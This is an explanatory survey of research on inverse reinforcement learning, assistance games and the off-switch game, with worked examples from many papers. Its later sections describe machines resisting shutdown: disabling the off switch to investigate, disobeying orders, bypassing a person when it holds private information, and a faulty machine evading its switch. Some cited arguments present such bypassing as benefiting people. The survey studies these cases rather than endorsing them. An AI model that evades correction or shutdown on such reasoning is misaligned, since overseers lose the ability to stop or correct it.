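Researchers can separate a person's values from their biases if they already know what the person wants in some tasks. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to imitate how a demonstrator plans, instead of assuming a particular bias. In one version, the network learned from policies paired with known reward functions. They then searched for the reward function that would make the network reproduce a new policy. This could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network only approximated planning, and the resulting errors far outweighed the gain. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, machines would need some built-in knowledge of human biases.

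In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network to infer reward directly from behaviour, without modelling the planner. The network learns from examples in which the reward is known. In the main experiments, the behaviour came from a simulated robot arm. The training data covered 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 situations labelled with their true reward.

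In one test, the task was to pick up an object and place it at a goal, but the demonstrator arm only reached towards the goal, like a person pointing. The network inferred a reward function from these gestures, and the researchers trained a new policy on it. They scored the policy by how much of the initial distance to the goal it closed, with 1 as a perfect score. Over 30 trials it averaged 0.822, compared with 0.903 for a policy trained on the true reward. Methods that assume the demonstrator is doing the task scored zero or below. The network also did well when the arm reached for a predictably wrong place, such as the mirror image of the goal. A demonstrator that always reaches for the mirror image is much like the anti-rational planner, and the labelled examples allow the machine to interpret its behaviour.

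The method also did nearly as well as possible on the 2019 benchmark, but it needs many labels. In a harder version of the pick-and-place task, where the demonstrator arm circled a wrong position, cutting the data to 80 tasks with 100 labelled situations each reduced the score from 0.78 to 0.02. When the labels didn't cover places the robot might explore, the inferred reward sometimes had errors that the new policy exploited.

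Above all, the demonstrator must behave the same way in training and in use. A scripted robot arm does this by design. For humans, researchers would have to assume that the biases people show in tasks with known goals, such as games, carry over to the decisions that matter, which behaviour in the games can't confirm.

### Acting despite ambiguity

A machine may not need to know exactly what someone wants if it can find a plan that is acceptable under everything the person might want, given the data. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, collect all the reward functions that fit the data in a "feasible set". Their method calculates the worst loss each choice could cause under any reward in the set, then picks the choice whose worst loss is smallest. Suppose two reward functions remain. Plan A is perfect under one and loses 10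 points under the other, while plan B loses 4 points under either. The method picks B and reports a worst loss of 4.

The reported figure is useful in itself because people can see from it when the data are too limited for the intended use. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that in some problems even the best choice has an unacceptable worst case, and then the only remedies are more feedback or a weaker guarantee. Their efficient algorithm covers a narrower task, estimating how strongly someone prefers one policy to another.

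This approach limits the damage from ambiguity but not from a misspecified human model, because that model determines which rewards belong to the set. A wrong model may exclude the true reward. If the model is loose enough to allow every planner, it excludes no rewards, and the guarantee becomes as weak as the one in the impossibility result, a regret of half the maximum.

### People who are still learning, and people who look a few steps ahead

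Other researchers are replacing particular assumptions about people with more realistic ones. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider someone who is still finding out what they like, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues first assume only that the viewer's average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. A recommender can then do almost as well as the viewer by suggesting whatever the viewer chose last. If the viewer's total regret after T choices is at most f(T), the recommender's is at most 1 + f(T). But the researchers proved that no method is guaranteed to recover how much the viewer likes each genre. Someone who slightly prefers thrillers to comedies and someone who detests comedies can both end up watching only thrillers.

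If the viewer's choices remain noisy while their estimates of their own tastes converge on the truth, the machine can learn more. It counts how often they pick each genre and applies the noisy-choice formula in reverse to infer their tastes, so it learns more about a genre they pick occasionally than about one they have dropped. The proof assumes that the noise level is known. All of these results also assume that the viewer's tastes are fixed, and the work is entirely mathematical.

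Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, relax a different assumption, that people plan indefinitely far ahead. Their method learns several policies that share one reward function but sum it over different numbers of steps. Another network estimates how much weight to give each policy in each situation. They applied the method to 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway, and tested it on road layouts and traffic scenarios not used in training.

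| Share of actions predicted correctly | Road crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| IRL with variable foresight | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Plain imitation, no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Variable foresight predicted people's actions clearly better than the standard method, which was used for the four-legged robot that learned to crawl, but plain imitation predicted them better still without inferring any goal. The two IRL methods also learned similar rewards, with average correlations of about 0.75 for the crossing and 0.86 for the highway, roughly as high as between repeated runs of the same method. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from a better planner. Prediction scores can't show whether either reward is what the participants cared about, since a wrong pair of planner and reward can predict every action perfectly.

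### Where the missing assumption could come from

People infer each other's wishes all the time, and they often agree about what someone wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions because no amount of observation can establish them.

Observing how a person reasons might provide some of the information about their values that behaviour doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if he held the only one that would beat it. She calls his bet. She may want to win the money and believe the odds favour her, or she may have the opposite goal of losing to flatter Bob and believe his confidence means he has the better hand. Someone who could observe her reasoning would see whether she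 was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But they would first have to know which of her brain states represented the cards, which also requires an assumption.

The theorem proves that some assumption about people must come from outside their behaviour. A usable assumption may still exist, and Armstrong and Mindermann write that their result is "no reason for despair". They hope that a few modest assumptions, with enough data, will let us infer the rest. In chess, assuming that players usually want to win is enough to rule out the absurd explanations. It is much harder to find such an assumption for someone who turns down a better job to stay near their parents, because even people who know them well may disagree about whether that was a mistake.

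## What changes when the person and the machine work towards the same unknown goal?

In IRL, a person acts as if alone while a machine watches. But people who want a machine's help usually slow down, point things out and correct mistakes. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) models this behaviour by treating the person and the machine as a team. The machine still needs a human model, but the model now has to describe someone who chooses actions partly to teach the machine.

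Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed CIRL to fix two weaknesses of IRL. First, a machine could copy a person's reward function and pursue it as its own. A machine that watched people drink coffee in the morning would then try to get coffee for itself instead of for them. In CIRL, the machine always aims to maximise the person's reward, and learning about that reward only changes how it does so. Second, watching someone do a task efficiently is often a poor way to learn it. Someone who makes a quick cup of coffee doesn't show where the spare coffee is, or what to do if the pot stays on the hotplate too long.

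### The rules of the game

A CIRL game, which later papers call an assistance game, has a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, and the probability of each next state given the current state and both actions. A parameter θ stands for the person's goal, and the reward function R(s, h, m; θ) gives both players the same reward when the person takes action h and the machine takes action m in state s. The game also has a discount factor and a prior over starting states and goals.

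At the start of the game, θ is drawn at random, and only the person sees it. At each step, both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. The machine updates its belief about θ by Bayes' theorem, as in Bayesian IRL, but it bases the probability of each of the person's actions on the strategy of someone who may be teaching it. θ stays the same throughout the game and describes one person's goal, so if several people have conflicting goals, there is no single θ to learn.

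Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best pair of strategies is equivalent to a planning problem for one imaginary coordinator who cannot see θ. The coordinator tells the machine what to do and gives the person a rule listing an action for every possible θ. This problem has only as many hidden states as there are combinations of world state and goal. The machine can therefore choose its actions using only the current world state and its current belief about θ, without remembering the history that led to them.

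These results describe the best the two players could do if they agreed on their strategies before the person learned θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow such an agreement.

### Paperclips and staples

In the main example, the person and the machine each move once. The person first makes two items: two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The machine then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. θ can be anything from 0 to 1, and the machine starts with no information about its value.

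Suppose the person ignores the machine and makes whichever pair is worth the most. Two paperclips are worth 2θ, two staples are worth 2(1 − θ), and one of each is worth 1, so one of each is a best choice only when θ = 0.5, where all three options tie. A machine programmed with this assumption can infer from two staples that θ is between 0 and 0.5. At the average of that range, 0.25, 90 staples are worth 67.5 and 50 of each are worth 50, so the machine makes 90 staples. Likewise, it responds to two paperclips by making 90 paperclips. If the person makes one of each, θ must be 0.5, and the machine makes 50 of each.

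Now suppose the person anticipates these responses, and that θ is 0.49.

| Person makes | Value | Machine makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

The person loses 0.02 on their own move but gains 4.10 on the machine's. The gain is larger than the loss because the machine produces much more than the person does. For any θ below 0.5, starting with two staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ), while starting with one of each always leads to 51. One of each is therefore better when θ is above 41/92 (about 0.446) and, by symmetry, below 51/92 (about 0.554).

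The machine has no reason to change its responses when the person starts teaching. If the person makes two staples, θ must now be below 41/92, so making 90 staples is an even safer choice. Each strategy is therefore the best reply to the other. The average improvement is small, though. If every θ is equally likely, teaching raises the expected total from 69 to about 69.3, because in nine cases out of ten the person's preference is strong enough for the obvious move to lead the machine to the right response.

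### Demonstrations that teach

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a larger problem, in which a simulated person steered a robot around a grid and the robot then had to collect reward on its own from a random starting point. The robot learned through maximum entropy IRL, which assumes that the demonstrator isn't trying to teach. An expert demonstrator went straight to the square with the most reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where that square was. A teaching demonstrator also visited a second area of high reward. The program that planned the teaching path favored high reward and penalized differences between the path's feature totals and those the robot would expect from someone with that θ.

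The experiment tested both demonstrators on 500 randomly drawn reward functions, with either 3 or 10 features. Robots that learned from the teaching paths lost less reward and inferred reward functions closer to the true ones in both cases. The robot also did best when its model of the person included a moderate amount of noise. If the model treated the person's behaviour as pure noise, the robot learned nothing, and if it assumed perfect behaviour, many different reward functions predicted the same path. But a program did all the teaching, using an exact model of how the robot would interpret each path.

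### From recipes to houses

Even small games were hard to solve at first, because the coordinator has to consider every rule the person might follow. In a kitchen with three ingredients, the person has four moves, counting waiting. With four possible recipes, there are 4⁴ = 256 rules linking recipes to moves, and 1,024 combinations once the machine's four moves are included. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method that removes most of this work. Since the person knows the goal, the algorithm can calculate their reply to any given plan for the machine directly, which leaves only the machine's four moves to search. In a simpler kitchen with three recipes, this cut the solving time from 395 seconds to 0.11. The old method ran out of memory with four recipes, while the new one solved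 a game with six in 0.31 seconds. The new method also works if the person's replies are noisy.

The solutions included signals that make sense only between partners. When the choice was between soup and a sandwich, a person who wanted soup began with tomatoes, which the sandwich didn't need. A person who wanted a sandwich waited, even though this wasted a turn. Adding bread or meat would have fitted either meal, but the machine could infer the choice from the wait, because someone who wanted soup would have added tomatoes. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) calculated in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* that, in a similar kitchen with four recipes, the pair would cook the right meal 97 percent of the time if the person, despite occasional mistakes, chose actions to teach the machine and the machine interpreted them that way. With ordinary IRL, the figure was 46 percent.

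*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses the block-building game Minecraft. The person has a house in mind, and the machine has to help build it without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Both players gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose one for each wrong change.

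A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed at this. Early in training, most of its guesses about the house were wrong and lowered its score, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates guessing from acting. One part of its neural network predicts which block belongs at each location, and another predicts what the person will do next. A search procedure adapted from the chess and Go program AlphaZero then uses both predictions to simulate the results of possible moves and choose among them.

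Laidlaw and colleagues trained their assistant with a simulated person, so it mattered how closely the simulation matched real players. After five minutes, real players had finished 42 percent of a house, while models that maximised reward had finished at least 96 percent. A model that imitated recordings of five people had finished 17 percent. Combining imitation with planning gave 44 percent, and the researchers used that model to train the assistant. In simulation, the assistant built 26 percent of the house and cut the simulated person's actions from 245 to 179.

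Real participants then built the same house alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human helper, and with a machine trained to imitate such a helper. On a five-point scale, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the human expert's at 4.0 and the imitator's at 1.7. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. If it built a wall too high and the player broke one block, it removed the other extra blocks. These results are good evidence that a machine can act usefully while very unsure of the goal. They are weaker evidence about CIRL's account of teaching, because AssistanceZero only finds the machine's best reply to a fixed model of the person. The test houses were new but came from the same collection as the training houses, so the machine's prior was good.

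### Asking or acting

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way, with chat messages as the moves and task descriptions as the possible goals. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory without any training. Its system, REVOIR, uses a language model to list what the user might mean, then compares the value of acting now with the value of asking first.

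Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings. A right result is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and asking the user a question subtracts 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.5 on average and asking first is worth 0.8, so the assistant should ask. If the user can correct a wrong result, and doing so subtracts only 0.1, acting at once is worth 0.95 on average because a correction is needed only half the time. The assistant should then act without asking.

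In a test on household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of users' preferences. A model fine-tuned by other researchers to ask good questions satisfied 44 percent and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions the longer they reasoned. However, language models played the users in this test. REVOIR also plans only one exchange ahead, because exact planning is infeasible in conversation.

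### What efficient methods can guarantee

Two results from July 2026 address how well assistance games can be solved in theory. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated game whose goal may change every round. The person sees the goal and acts, the machine sees only the action and responds, and both then see the reward. The benchmark is the total reward of the best fixed pair of strategies, chosen with hindsight. Even with only ten goals and five actions for each player, there are 5¹⁵ such pairs, or about 30 billion.

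They give both players learning methods that run in a reasonable time and earn an average reward approaching at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the benchmark. They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless two classes of computational problems, RP and NP, are equal, which most computer scientists believe is false. The problem is hard because a person with fewer actions than goals must use some actions for several goals, and the machine must choose one response to each action that serves all of those goals as well as possible. Each extra response adds less when the others already cover most goals, and 63 percent is a familiar limit for problems of this kind. The proof concerns the worst case, so a method can do much better in a particular game, as AssistanceZero's results suggest.

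*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies a class of games that a machine can solve exactly and quickly. In the paper's example, two blocks are already stacked, and the person adds a block before the machine adds another. The goal is one of two shapes, called A and B here to simplify the paper's notation. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top.

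A person who wants A must place a block at the side, while a person who wants B and ignores the machine is equally likely to place it in either position. If the machine's prior probability for A is b, a block at the side raises it to

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b/(1 + b).

If b is 0.2, the result is only 1/3, so the machine still bets on B and puts its block on top. If the person puts a block on top instead, the machine puts one at the side, which also makes B. The person therefore cannot get shape A, and this holds for any b below 1/3. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a machine incorrigible, because the person has no way to correct it. Corrigibility is also the subject of the off-switch game, where the correction is to shut the machine down.

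Their method adds one round of reasoning. The machine models a person who predicts how an IRL machine would respond, including its occasional slips. If that person wanted B, they would start with the block on top, because that makes clear where the machine should put its own. A block at the side must then mean A, so the machine can infer A with certainty after one move. The method is exact if every goal has its own signal and no signal has a downside for the person. Its running time is proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions each player has. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested it only in this example, without human participants, and the certainty depends on the person always choosing the best action.

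### Teaching where there is none

A signal works only if both sides read it the same way. Fisac and colleagues describe a person who can press a red or a blue button to ask a machine for a red or a blue object. "Red means red" is the natural convention, but "red means blue" works equally well if the person and the machine both follow it, so there is no mathematical reason in the game to prefer either.

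A machine can also infer a signal where the person didn't intend one. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that is trying to learn whether it may walk on the grass and sees someone take the pavement. If grass is allowed, a person who isn't thinking about the robot is equally likely to take either route, so the robot should lower its probability that grass is allowed from, say, one in two to one in three. But if grass were allowed, a teacher would have walked on it to show this, so a robot that assumes it is being taught concludes that grass is forbidden, even if the person meant nothing by their choice.

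Milli and Dragan proved that, in any game where both players share a reward, a machine that wrongly expects teaching never does better than one that wrongly expects no teaching. If a person teaches, a machine that expects teaching does at least as well as one that doesn't, because its strategy is the best reply to a teacher. If a machine expects no teaching, a person who teaches does at least as well with it as one who ignores it, because teaching is defined as an improvement on ignoring the machine. If a person ignores the machine, a machine that expects this does at least as well as one that expects teaching. Together, these comparisons rank all four pairings, and the machine that wrongly expects teaching comes last or ties for last.

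The block example shows how large the difference can be. If 20 percent of people want shape A and the machine knows this, the shares of wrongly built shapes are:

| | Person teaches | Person ignores the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Machine expects teaching | 0% | 40% |
| Machine expects no teaching | 20% | 20% |

The 40 percent are people who wanted B and happened to start at the side.

Milli and Dragan also used demonstrations from 60 people, who moved through a grid with tiles of three colours, each of which could be safe or lose them points. Some participants played only for themselves, while others knew that a learner would watch them and that they would earn a bonus for the learner's points. With people who weren't teaching, the machine built to assume teaching did worse than the one that wasn't, as the theorem predicts. But it also did slightly worse with people who were trying to teach,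 although that difference was not significant. Only 70 percent of those people were described better by the standard model of teaching than by the model of people who act for themselves. In simulations, a similar mix of people explained only part of the machine's poor results. A model that predicted the demonstrations better did not help the machine infer the reward.

In simulations by Malik and colleagues, the success of a person and a cooperative machine depended heavily on how the person behaved. Teams cooked the right meal more than 90 percent of the time when the person taught the machine. When the person acted as if alone, the rate fell to about 70 percent for a perfectly rational person and about 40 percent for one whose choices were noisy. Their small pilot study found some signs that people do teach robots, but they describe it as very preliminary.

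Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a machine that interprets people's actions as teaching responds more strongly to those actions, which gives people more control even if its model of them is wrong. In the block example, someone who wants A can always get it from that machine but never from the other. However, people can use this control only if they know how the machine will interpret their actions, and those who don't know account for the 40 percent.

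### People who are still finding out

CIRL assumes that the person knows θ. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops this assumption. In its game, the person repeatedly suggests one of several options, such as ways of arranging a desk. The machine decides which option to use, and only the person experiences the reward.

If the person already knows which arrangement they like but sometimes slips, the machine can use the one they have suggested most often, and it will make only a limited number of mistakes. The same rule can fail permanently with someone who is still learning. They might try a new arrangement on a bad day, go back to the old one and never suggest the new one again. The machine would then treat their repeated choice as proof that they prefer the old one. To avoid this, the machine can occasionally use each option even if the person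 doesn't suggest it, so that they find out what it is like. Chan and colleagues proved that the team then settles on the best option, provided the person most often suggests whatever has worked best so far.

They also found that the best learner is not always the easiest to help. Someone who keeps an option after every success and switches after every failure does poorly alone, because they keep abandoning good options. But the machine can infer from each of their suggestions whether the last attempt succeeded. When success and failure are the only possible outcomes, the machine can use this information to do as well as if it saw the rewards itself.

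### Goals the machine has not considered

The prior must also give the true goal some probability, since Bayes' theorem can never raise a probability of zero. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) describes a person who pushes a robot arm away because it is too close to her. The robot doesn't represent distance from people, but it tracks distance from the table, which the push also changed. It therefore learns to move closer to the table. Keeping track of uncertainty doesn't prevent this, because the robot assumes that one of its hypotheses is correct.

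In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) have the robot estimate the person's goal together with β, which measures how reliably the person's actions serve that goal. If a push looks nearly random under every goal the robot can consider, the estimate of β falls and the robot learns little from the push. But a robot with many candidate goals can usually find one that fits any single push fairly well. If the person's actual goal isn't among them, the robot then mistakes the mismatch for ordinary noise until it has seen much more of the person's behaviour.

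With language models, the list of possible goals can grow during the conversation. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) describe a shopper who asks for cake ingredients, then specifies a vanilla cake for twelve, and says it must be dairy-free only after being asked a question. After each exchange, a language model in their system proposes new goals, drops unlikely ones and ranks the rest. In shopping, household and coding tasks, the system matched users' wishes better than systems that kept no explicit list. Ma and colleagues do not claim that it finds the best answer or converges on the right one. It can still miss a need, such as an allergy, that the shopper never mentions and the language model never proposes.

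## Does uncertainty about human wishes make a machine accept being switched off?

People can correct a machine by switching it off, but a machine with almost any goal has a reason to prevent this, even if nobody designed it to preserve itself, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A CIRL machine might behave differently because it is unsure about the goal it shares with the person, so it could treat the person's attempt to switch it off as evidence that its plan is bad.

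### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the question to one decision. The machine has a plan but doesn't know the plan's value to the person, U. Carrying out the plan without asking, for example by disabling the switch first, yields U. Switching itself off yields 0. The machine can also defer by announcing the plan and waiting for the person to allow it or press the switch.

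A rational person who knows U allows the plan when U is positive and presses the switch when it is negative. Deferring therefore yields whichever is larger, U or 0. This is never less than U and never less than 0, so the same holds on average:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The right-hand side is the best the machine can do without the person. Deferring to a rational person is therefore never worse, and it is strictly better if the machine thinks U could be either positive or negative.

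Suppose the plan's value to the person, U, is +10 with probability 0.6 and −12 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2 on average. Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person stops the plan whenever it is bad. Deferring is better only because the person's choice depends on U. If a coin toss decided whether to press the switch, deferring would be worth 0.6, half as much as acting at once, and the machine would do better to disable the switch.

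### Human error and machine confidence

People make mistakes, and a car taking a toddler to preschool alone shouldn't offer the child an off switch. If the person makes the wrong choice at rate e, deferring in the example is worth

(1 − e) × 0.6 × 10 − e × 0.4 × 12 = 6 − 10.8e.

This is better than acting as long as e is below 0.44. But this limit falls quickly as the machine becomes more confident that the plan is good.

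| Probability that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Deferring wins if the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.20 | 6.00 | 44% |
| 0.90 | 7.80 | 9.00 | 12% |
| 0.99 | 9.78 | 9.90 | 1.2% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a general version for a machine whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring over the best alternative is

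σ² × (average slope) − |μ| × (probability of being overruled).

The slope measures how sharply the person's chance of allowing the plan rises with U. The machine is overruled when the person rejects its best guess. If the slope is zero, the person's choices carry no information about U, so deferring can't help.

Designers could make the machine less sure than its evidence warrants. In simulations, this strengthened the machine's incentive to defer but made it worse at choosing which plan to propose, especially when it had more plans to choose from. The machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

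### When disobedience serves the person better

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a machine that receives a series of orders and learns from them what the person wants. They proved that if its model of the person is correct, acting on its best estimate does at least as well on average as obeying every order. Obeying every order is optimal only if the person never gives a wrong one. The machine also obeys less as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are the best option.

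This is what a good assistant would do, and it benefits error-prone people most in the long run. It also makes the machine's obedience temporary, because once the machine has finished learning, people can count on it to let them stop it only if it calculates that stopping is best.

### Fully updated deference

The off-switch game assumes that the machine can learn about U only from what the person does with the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. In the example with a 0.6 chance of a good plan, a machine that could find out U for itself would get 6, the same as if it deferred to a perfect judge. If the person errs 5 percent of the time, deferring is worth only 5.46. The machine would then do better to disable the switch and investigate, unless investigating lowers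 its payoff by more than 0.54.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call this problem fully updated deference. It can arise before the machine has finished learning, because if the machine can predict that it will eventually know enough to act alone, it already has a reason to avoid being shut down.

A machine that accepts being switched off only while it is uncertain about human wishes is dangerous if its learning leads it to the wrong values. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), which includes an exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell, gives the example of a machine whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The machine is unsure which colour that is, so it asks, and people tell it red. It then has nothing more to learn from them that would help it reach that goal, and being shut down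 would only prevent it from making red paperclips.

Russell replied that a machine could become certain of such a goal only if its prior assigned zero probability to every other goal. With a broader prior, it would remain cautious and ask permission. It would have to ask even before continuing to observe if observing might do harm, for instance by using scarce resources. Russell added that a machine with slightly wrong values might still give people 99.9 percent of what they could have had, probably far more than they would achieve without it. On this view, a machine that has learned the right values, or nearly the right ones, may not need correcting.

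Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops investigating when gathering more evidence is no longer worthwhile, which can happen long before it is certain. He also expects any learning rule people now know how to write to give the machine values far from human ones. The two therefore disagree mainly about whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human values that no further evidence would correct.

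Russell's reply assumes that the machine has both a broad prior and a model of humans accurate enough for the evidence to lead it to the right values. Skalse and Abate proved that, in the worst case, even a small error in that model can ruin the inference. Nobody has shown that a learning method can become 99.9 percent right about human values in general, so that accuracy can't be assumed. Even if the machine knew someone's values perfectly, the off switch would still be useful, because the person might know a fact about the world that makes the machine's plan disastrous.

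### Errors in the machine itself

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which the machine's uncertainty does not protect the person. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the person and a safe one is worth 1. Only the person knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. One machine in ten has a programming error that changes the minus sign to a plus.

A faulty machine values the risky action at 2 or 54, so it always takes that action. It is still unsure about θ, but learning θ would not change its choice. In 5 percent of cases, the machine is faulty and θ is 1, and the person loses 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. The other 95 percent of cases can raise the average by at most 1.9, so the person loses on average whatever orders they give. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty machine expects to do better by ignoring it.

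Programming the machine to obey every shutdown order helps. The person can order the safe action and then shut the machine down if it takes the risky one, which gives an average of 0.9. But if a faulty machine can bypass the point where the switch works, it will, and the average becomes negative again. Carey also considers rewarding the machine for shutting down. A large reward makes sound machines shut down too. A reward equal to what the machine would otherwise have received works if avoiding the switch slightly lowers the machine's total reward, but fails if avoiding it brings even a small gain, such as being able to use the switch for spare parts.

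The theorems about deference don't cover such a machine, because they assume that its beliefs follow correctly from a correct model. Milli and colleagues found a less extreme version of the problem in simulations. When the machine's model left out features that mattered to the person, it disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than a machine that obeyed every order. Irrelevant extra features made it more obedient, and it still learned what the person wanted. The researchers therefore recommend including too many features in a machine's model rather than too few, and making the machine err towards obedience for now.

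They also proposed a test for missing features. The machine obeys its first ten orders and checks whether its method of inference, given each order on its own, would have led it to choose the same action. If it often would not have, its model is probably missing something, and it continues to obey. This worked in their simulations. Carey objects that a machine can pass such a test and still be broken. For example, a machine might be unable to tell a good action from a bad one and always perform the bad one. By its own assessment, it would be predicting the person perfectly, and if the good action were shutting down, it would never shut down.

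Carey's alternative is a small module that watches for shutdown orders and is simple enough for engineers to verify rigorously. It should work even if the prior, the reward function and the list of actions all contain large errors. The rest of the machine must also have no incentive to remove the module, and Carey's attempted repairs did not achieve this.

### Private information

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) and found that a machine may have reason to bypass even a perfectly rational person. In their example, someone wants to delete files. The person knows whether the old or new version of the operating system is running, and the machine knows which version the deletion code was written for. All four combinations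 are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Value of running the code | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks, the person learns nothing about the code from its request. With version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so the person refuses. With version 2.0, it is worth 2, so the person agrees. The overall average is 1.

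The pair can do better if the machine runs old code immediately and asks only about new code. The person can then infer from a request that the code is new, so they can agree if the version is 2.0 and refuse if it is 1.0. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 1.75, and no other arrangement does as well. The person benefits on average, even though the machine bypasses them half the time.

The original result still holds if the machine knows nothing useful that the person doesn't, or if it can pass on everything it has observed. Garber and colleagues proved that when neither condition holds, giving the person more information, giving the machine less, or allowing limited communication can each make the machine defer less under the best arrangement. More information or communication never lowers the average payoff, but it can allow new arrangements in which the machine asks the person only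 in certain cases. A machine designed to maximize people's average payoff may therefore leave them with less control.

*Human Control* (2023), by Carey and Tom Everitt, lists four conditions that together are enough to make a CIRL machine shut down whenever an attentive person would want it to. Two of them are that the machine knows what the person has observed and that the person never requests a shutdown unnecessarily.

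The machine must also lose nothing by asking, a point Garber and colleagues credit to Freedman and Gleave (2022). In the earlier example, a machine that is 99 percent confident gains only 0.12 by deferring to a perfect judge, so it has no incentive to defer if it would lose more than that by being interrupted.

The original model also didn't specify where the machine's beliefs came from. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) addressed this in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*. In their version, the person first sends examples of their preferences, such as which of two risotto recipes they like better. The machine learns from these and then acts, defers or does nothing. If the person sometimes chooses wrongly, the machine will defer only if it represents its own uncertainty about their preferences, which a standard neural network that outputs a single estimate of value doesn't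 do. The person has no incentive to lie about their preferences in this game.

With several machines, it is harder to predict when they will defer. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) analyses two machines that can each either act or ask the same person for guidance. When the machines were unsure whether their interests conflicted, in some cases one of them became more willing to defer as the person became less rational.

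### Ranking obedience above the task

If uncertainty can't guarantee deference, designers could make deference a goal in itself. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives a machine five separate objectives in order of priority: waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The machine adds them up using weights chosen so that no gain on the task can make up for failing to wait for approval. This is possible because the task reward has a fixed maximum.

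Nayebi proved that in a single round such a machine always waits for approval, whatever it believes and however unreliable the person is. This is also the machine's main drawback. If it is 99 percent sure that its plan is good and the person decides by tossing a coin, it still waits and loses half the plan's expected value. Nayebi also shows that a fully corrigible machine can still do harm on average, and guarantees a benefit only if the person reliably stops bad plans.

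In practice, the machine would have to learn the five objectives from data. The probability of a safety failure in one round is at most proportional to its learning and planning errors. A similar theorem covers many rounds, but it requires every safety margin to exceed a term that grows with the discount factor. With the weights ranked as required, that is possible only if the discount factor is below 1/9, so the machine must give a reward at the next step less than a ninth of the weight it gives the same reward now.

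Someone might also tamper with the machine, and Nayebi proved that no program can determine, for every possible machine and environment, whether the machine will ever become unsafe. However, it is feasible to check whether a machine stays safe for a limited number of steps.

### Rewarding the machine as if it had refused

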